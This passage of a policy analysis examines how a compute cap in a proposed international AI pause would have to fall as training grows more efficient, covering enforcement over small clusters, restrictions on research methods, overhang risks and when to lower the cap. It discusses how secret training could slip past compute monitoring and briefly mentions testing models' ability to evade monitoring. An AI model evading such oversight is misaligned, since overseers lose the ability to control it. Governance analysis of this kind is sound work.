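As training methods improve, a developer in a monitored data centre first becomes able to train a dangerous model without exceeding the cap, so governments have to lower it. Later, the same training fits on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and governments can no longer enforce a lower cap. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

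His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could not cause a catastrophe themselves but could substantially help to develop a model that could. Governments might therefore have to lower the cap if a small model were very good at AI research.

Barnett wants governments to act before such a model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so governments would have to monitor far more hardware once it had been trained. They also couldn't verify that a developer had deleted every copy. The paper rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett found earlier that much research on training methods needs little compute, so a cap alone wouldn't stop that progress.

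### A schedule for lowering the cap

To hold the capability of permitted models constant, governments would have to lower the cap as fast as training became more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

*cap = starting cap / gᵗ*

The table starts at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and uses three of the disputed rates of improvement.

| Years | 1.6x a year | 3x a year | 10x a year |
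|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 10²³ |
| 2 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 10²² |
| 3 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² | 10²¹ |
| 4 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²² | 10²⁰ |

The cap could fall more slowly if the pause slowed research. If compute for experiments stopped growing when efficiency was improving 3x a year, the cap under the model by Whitfill and colleagues would be between 10²³ and 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP after four years, about ten times as high as if efficiency kept improving 3x a year.

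A lower cap is harder to enforce. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, partly because they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If the cap fell by a factor of 1.6 each year, then after four years these clusters could reach it in 111 days. They could reach it in nine days if it fell by a factor of 3 each year, or in under two hours if it fell by a factor of 10.

Governments would therefore have to monitor smaller clusters too. Scher and colleagues calculate that if methods improved at that rate, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink to a third of its size each year. It would fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year. After four, it would be a fifth of an H100, about as fast as a top gaming card. They expect inspectors to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily but to struggle with those below 100. MIRI concedes that even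 the original 16-chip limit probably isn't reliably enforceable.

Cheaper chips would make secret training even easier. The think tank CNAS (2024) estimated that better chips and methods together cut the cost of training a model to a given level of capability about 1,000-fold in five years.

### What would become illegal first?

A falling cap would first rule out the largest general-purpose models it had allowed, then large protein and genome models. This table shows how many years would pass before each training run could no longer be repeated under the cap.

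| Training run | FLOP | 1.6x a year | 3x a year | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (general-purpose) | 6.5 × 10²³ | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| ESMC 6B (proteins) | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Evo 2 7B (genomes) | 9 × 10²² | 5.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| AlphaFold 3 (biomolecules) | 4 × 10²² | 6.8 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Aurora (weather) | 5 × 10²¹ | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.3 |

Although general-purpose models are at the top of the table, their developers would lose less than scientists would. The schedule lowers the cap only as fast as general-purpose training becomes more efficient, so a developer could still train a model as capable as Qwen3-30B-A3B, using fewer FLOP. But some of the methods that make this training more efficient, such as better filtering of web pages, don't help train a weather model. Unless methods in a scientific field improved just as quickly, its researchers would eventually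 need more FLOP than the cap allows.

If the cap fell threefold each year, nobody could legally repeat AlphaFold 3's training after three years, even if protein models had become no more dangerous. Scientific work would then depend on exemptions, and most of the leading models in biology and weather would need one within about five years. Under a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, only the successors to a few very large biology models would need an exemption.

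Besides exempting individual projects from the cap, MIRI's technical body could presume approval for a class of runs between 10²² FLOP and the cap. This would save scientists a lot of paperwork at first. But if the cap fell threefold a year, it would reach 10²² FLOP after about four years, and every run above that size would then need a full exemption.

Fine-tuning would stay legal for longer. If the draft's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training also fell 3x a year, the materials science project that used about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP would remain legal for more than five years. The project that adapted a model to Indian languages used about a hundred times as much compute and would become illegal after a year and a half.

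### Freezing the methods instead

MIRI's draft allows the cap to change, but it is also meant to slow progress so that the cap doesn't have to keep falling. It restricts research into training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on training across scattered small clusters and on more efficient AI chips. A division of the technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to permit under monitoring.

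The list of approved methods is a second safeguard. Any run above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on the list, which MIRI expects to contain those that existed before the agreement. Finding an unfamiliar method in a company's training code would give inspectors both evidence of illegal research and a reason to block the run.

The restrictions cover data as well as algorithms, because Scher and colleagues define methods to include selecting and generating training data. A list that left out data would miss much of the progress, since Patel and Han found that, in small training runs, newer data saved more compute than newer model designs.

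They give two reasons for restricting research besides the steady yearly gains. First, progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by 7.2x, or about two years of ordinary progress at once. A schedule based on average rates would leave the cap too high after a jump like that. Second, a completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that no cap would restrain it.

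In return, the cap could stay much steadier. The technical body could still lower it in an emergency, initially for 30 days. Keeping it lower after that would require approval from both the United States and China. Researchers on small scientific projects could plan several years ahead, and inspectors would not have to search for ever smaller clusters.

If methods improve 3x a year, they would add about 4 ECI points annually to the best small general-purpose model under a fixed cap, or 17 points over four years. Freezing methods would eliminate nearly all of this gain, along with much of the fall in prices that comes from small models matching larger ones.

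Some improvement would continue, because developers could still distil existing models, fine-tune them on new records, and adopt approved methods that their competitors already used. Adopting those methods might help a lot because companies differ so widely in efficiency. A company would presumably have to disclose a secret method to get it approved.

Science would lose less than general-purpose AI. The draft permits and encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling, and a shortage of measurements often limits scientific models more than a shortage of methods does. But a new design for reading long stretches of DNA might also help a chat model read long documents. A regulator would have to decide whether such a design counted as biology or general AI research, and a cautious one might refuse to allow it.

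Enforcement depends on monitoring people, so the draft proposes interviews with researchers, checks on their employment and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. *The Closing Window* warns that these measures would be far less effective once AI models could do the research. Companies already use AI heavily in their research, so the restrictions might also require monitoring how people use existing models.

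### The overhang objection

Critics of a pause worry about an overhang, a stock of unused methods or chips that would allow very fast progress if the limits ended. Larsen and colleagues raise this objection to a limit on pre-training that leaves research alone. Companies would keep looking for better methods, and if a company then broke the limit, or a rival stole the methods, it could quickly make up much of the lost ground. Lorica reports that Anthropic has a similar concern.

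Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, whose pre-training scores began improving about seven times faster in early 2026. The leading hypothesis in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and a backlog of compute within a few months.

A rough estimate of the possible jump after a four-year pause assumes that the cap then disappears and that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 9 ECI points. Before the pause, the compute used in frontier training runs was growing about fivefold a year.

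| What continued during the pause | Gain in the frontier when the pause ends |
|---|---|
| Neither research nor growth in chips | 0 points |
| Research, at 3x a year | 17 points |
| Growth in chips, at fivefold a year | 25 points |
| Both | 42 points |
| No pause at all, for comparison | 56 points |

Lowering the cap does not reduce any of these jumps, because the better methods still exist. MIRI's research restrictions would shrink the part of the jumps that comes from better methods. The draft also restricts research into better chips but lets factories keep producing existing designs, so some overhang of chips would still build up.

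Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers hardware growth more dangerous. It criticises AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, software progress pauses around 2030 but the world keeps building chips, so total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Companies could also develop new algorithms during the pause, but would have to publish them, and an international body would ban the dangerous ones. Anyone who broke the agreement could use the banned methods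 immediately.

The plan relies on deterrence to prevent this. Each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them if it detected a violation. Forethought doubts that a government would detect a violation within days, or would choose to destroy so much of the world economy if it did.

Larsen and colleagues reply that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. They think an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. Governments might also avoid a sudden jump by keeping the limits or lifting them gradually. In the calculation above, the frontier would still be 14 points lower after four years than without a pause, even if research and chip production both continued. But the last 42 points would come within a few training runs, leaving little time to test each new model.

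The strength of the objection depends partly on how dangerous AI would be without a pause. Forethought accepts that a faster explosion would add little risk if AI development without a pause was already almost certain to end in catastrophe. It would add much more if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion.

Forethought leans towards stopping the growth in chips and letting software improve slowly, the reverse of Plan A. Governments could add chips later, whereas it would be very hard to persuade anyone to destroy valuable data centres. This approach would preserve more of the improvement in small models, but it would also weaken a compute cap faster. One of Forethought's own reservations is that better software is likely to leak to secret projects. Its partial answer is to favour methods that work only at large scale, which would do little for anyone training under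 a low cap.

### The case for waiting

A government that lowered the cap immediately would give up benefits without knowing whether it had prevented any danger. If the dangerous level of capability is above that of the best existing models, as MIRI hopes, small models could improve for some time before reaching it.

Judging by benchmark scores, models trained under MIRI's cap would take about 1.6 to 3.3 years to catch up with the frontier. A government could hold the cap steady for most of that time without allowing any model more capable overall than those already in use. Lowering the cap by a factor of three each year from the first day would forgo about 13 points of improvement over three years.

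IFP, a think tank that promotes technological progress, makes a related argument about AI that automates AI research. It says slowing down could mean losing growth and medical advances, and proposes shifting resources away from the riskiest research only once AI crosses a carefully chosen threshold.

Waiting to lower the cap has risks even if small models stay behind the frontier. A company can monitor how people use a closed model and shut it off, but it can't do either with an equally capable open-weight model that runs on someone's own hardware. Barnett also stresses that nobody has a reliable way to tell when AI is approaching a point of no return. A government can raise the cap again if it lowers it too early, but it may not be able to remove a dangerous model if it waits too long.

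A much higher cap would postpone the problem but might not pause anything at first. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed all of those models. If the whole frontier is closer to 10²⁶ than to 10²⁷ FLOP, a fixed cap of 10²⁴ would also be safe for less time. At 3x a year, the simple estimate of how long permitted models would take to catch up would fall from 6.3 years to 4.2.

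Governments could also lower the cap in response to test results instead of on a timetable. MIRI's draft provides for tests of models trained between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, partly so that the technical body can adjust the thresholds. The AI Futures Project suggests using a measure such as the ECI to adjust its proposed limits on how companies use compute.

A limit on prediction error would not have to change as training became more efficient, but it could stop a less capable model while allowing a more capable one. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) relays Kaplan's example of GPT-4.5, which had a lower prediction error than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability scale to o3's 149. Kaplan would also track finished models' overall ability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. All of these tests require a trained model, so the first model to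 show that the cap was too high would already exist.
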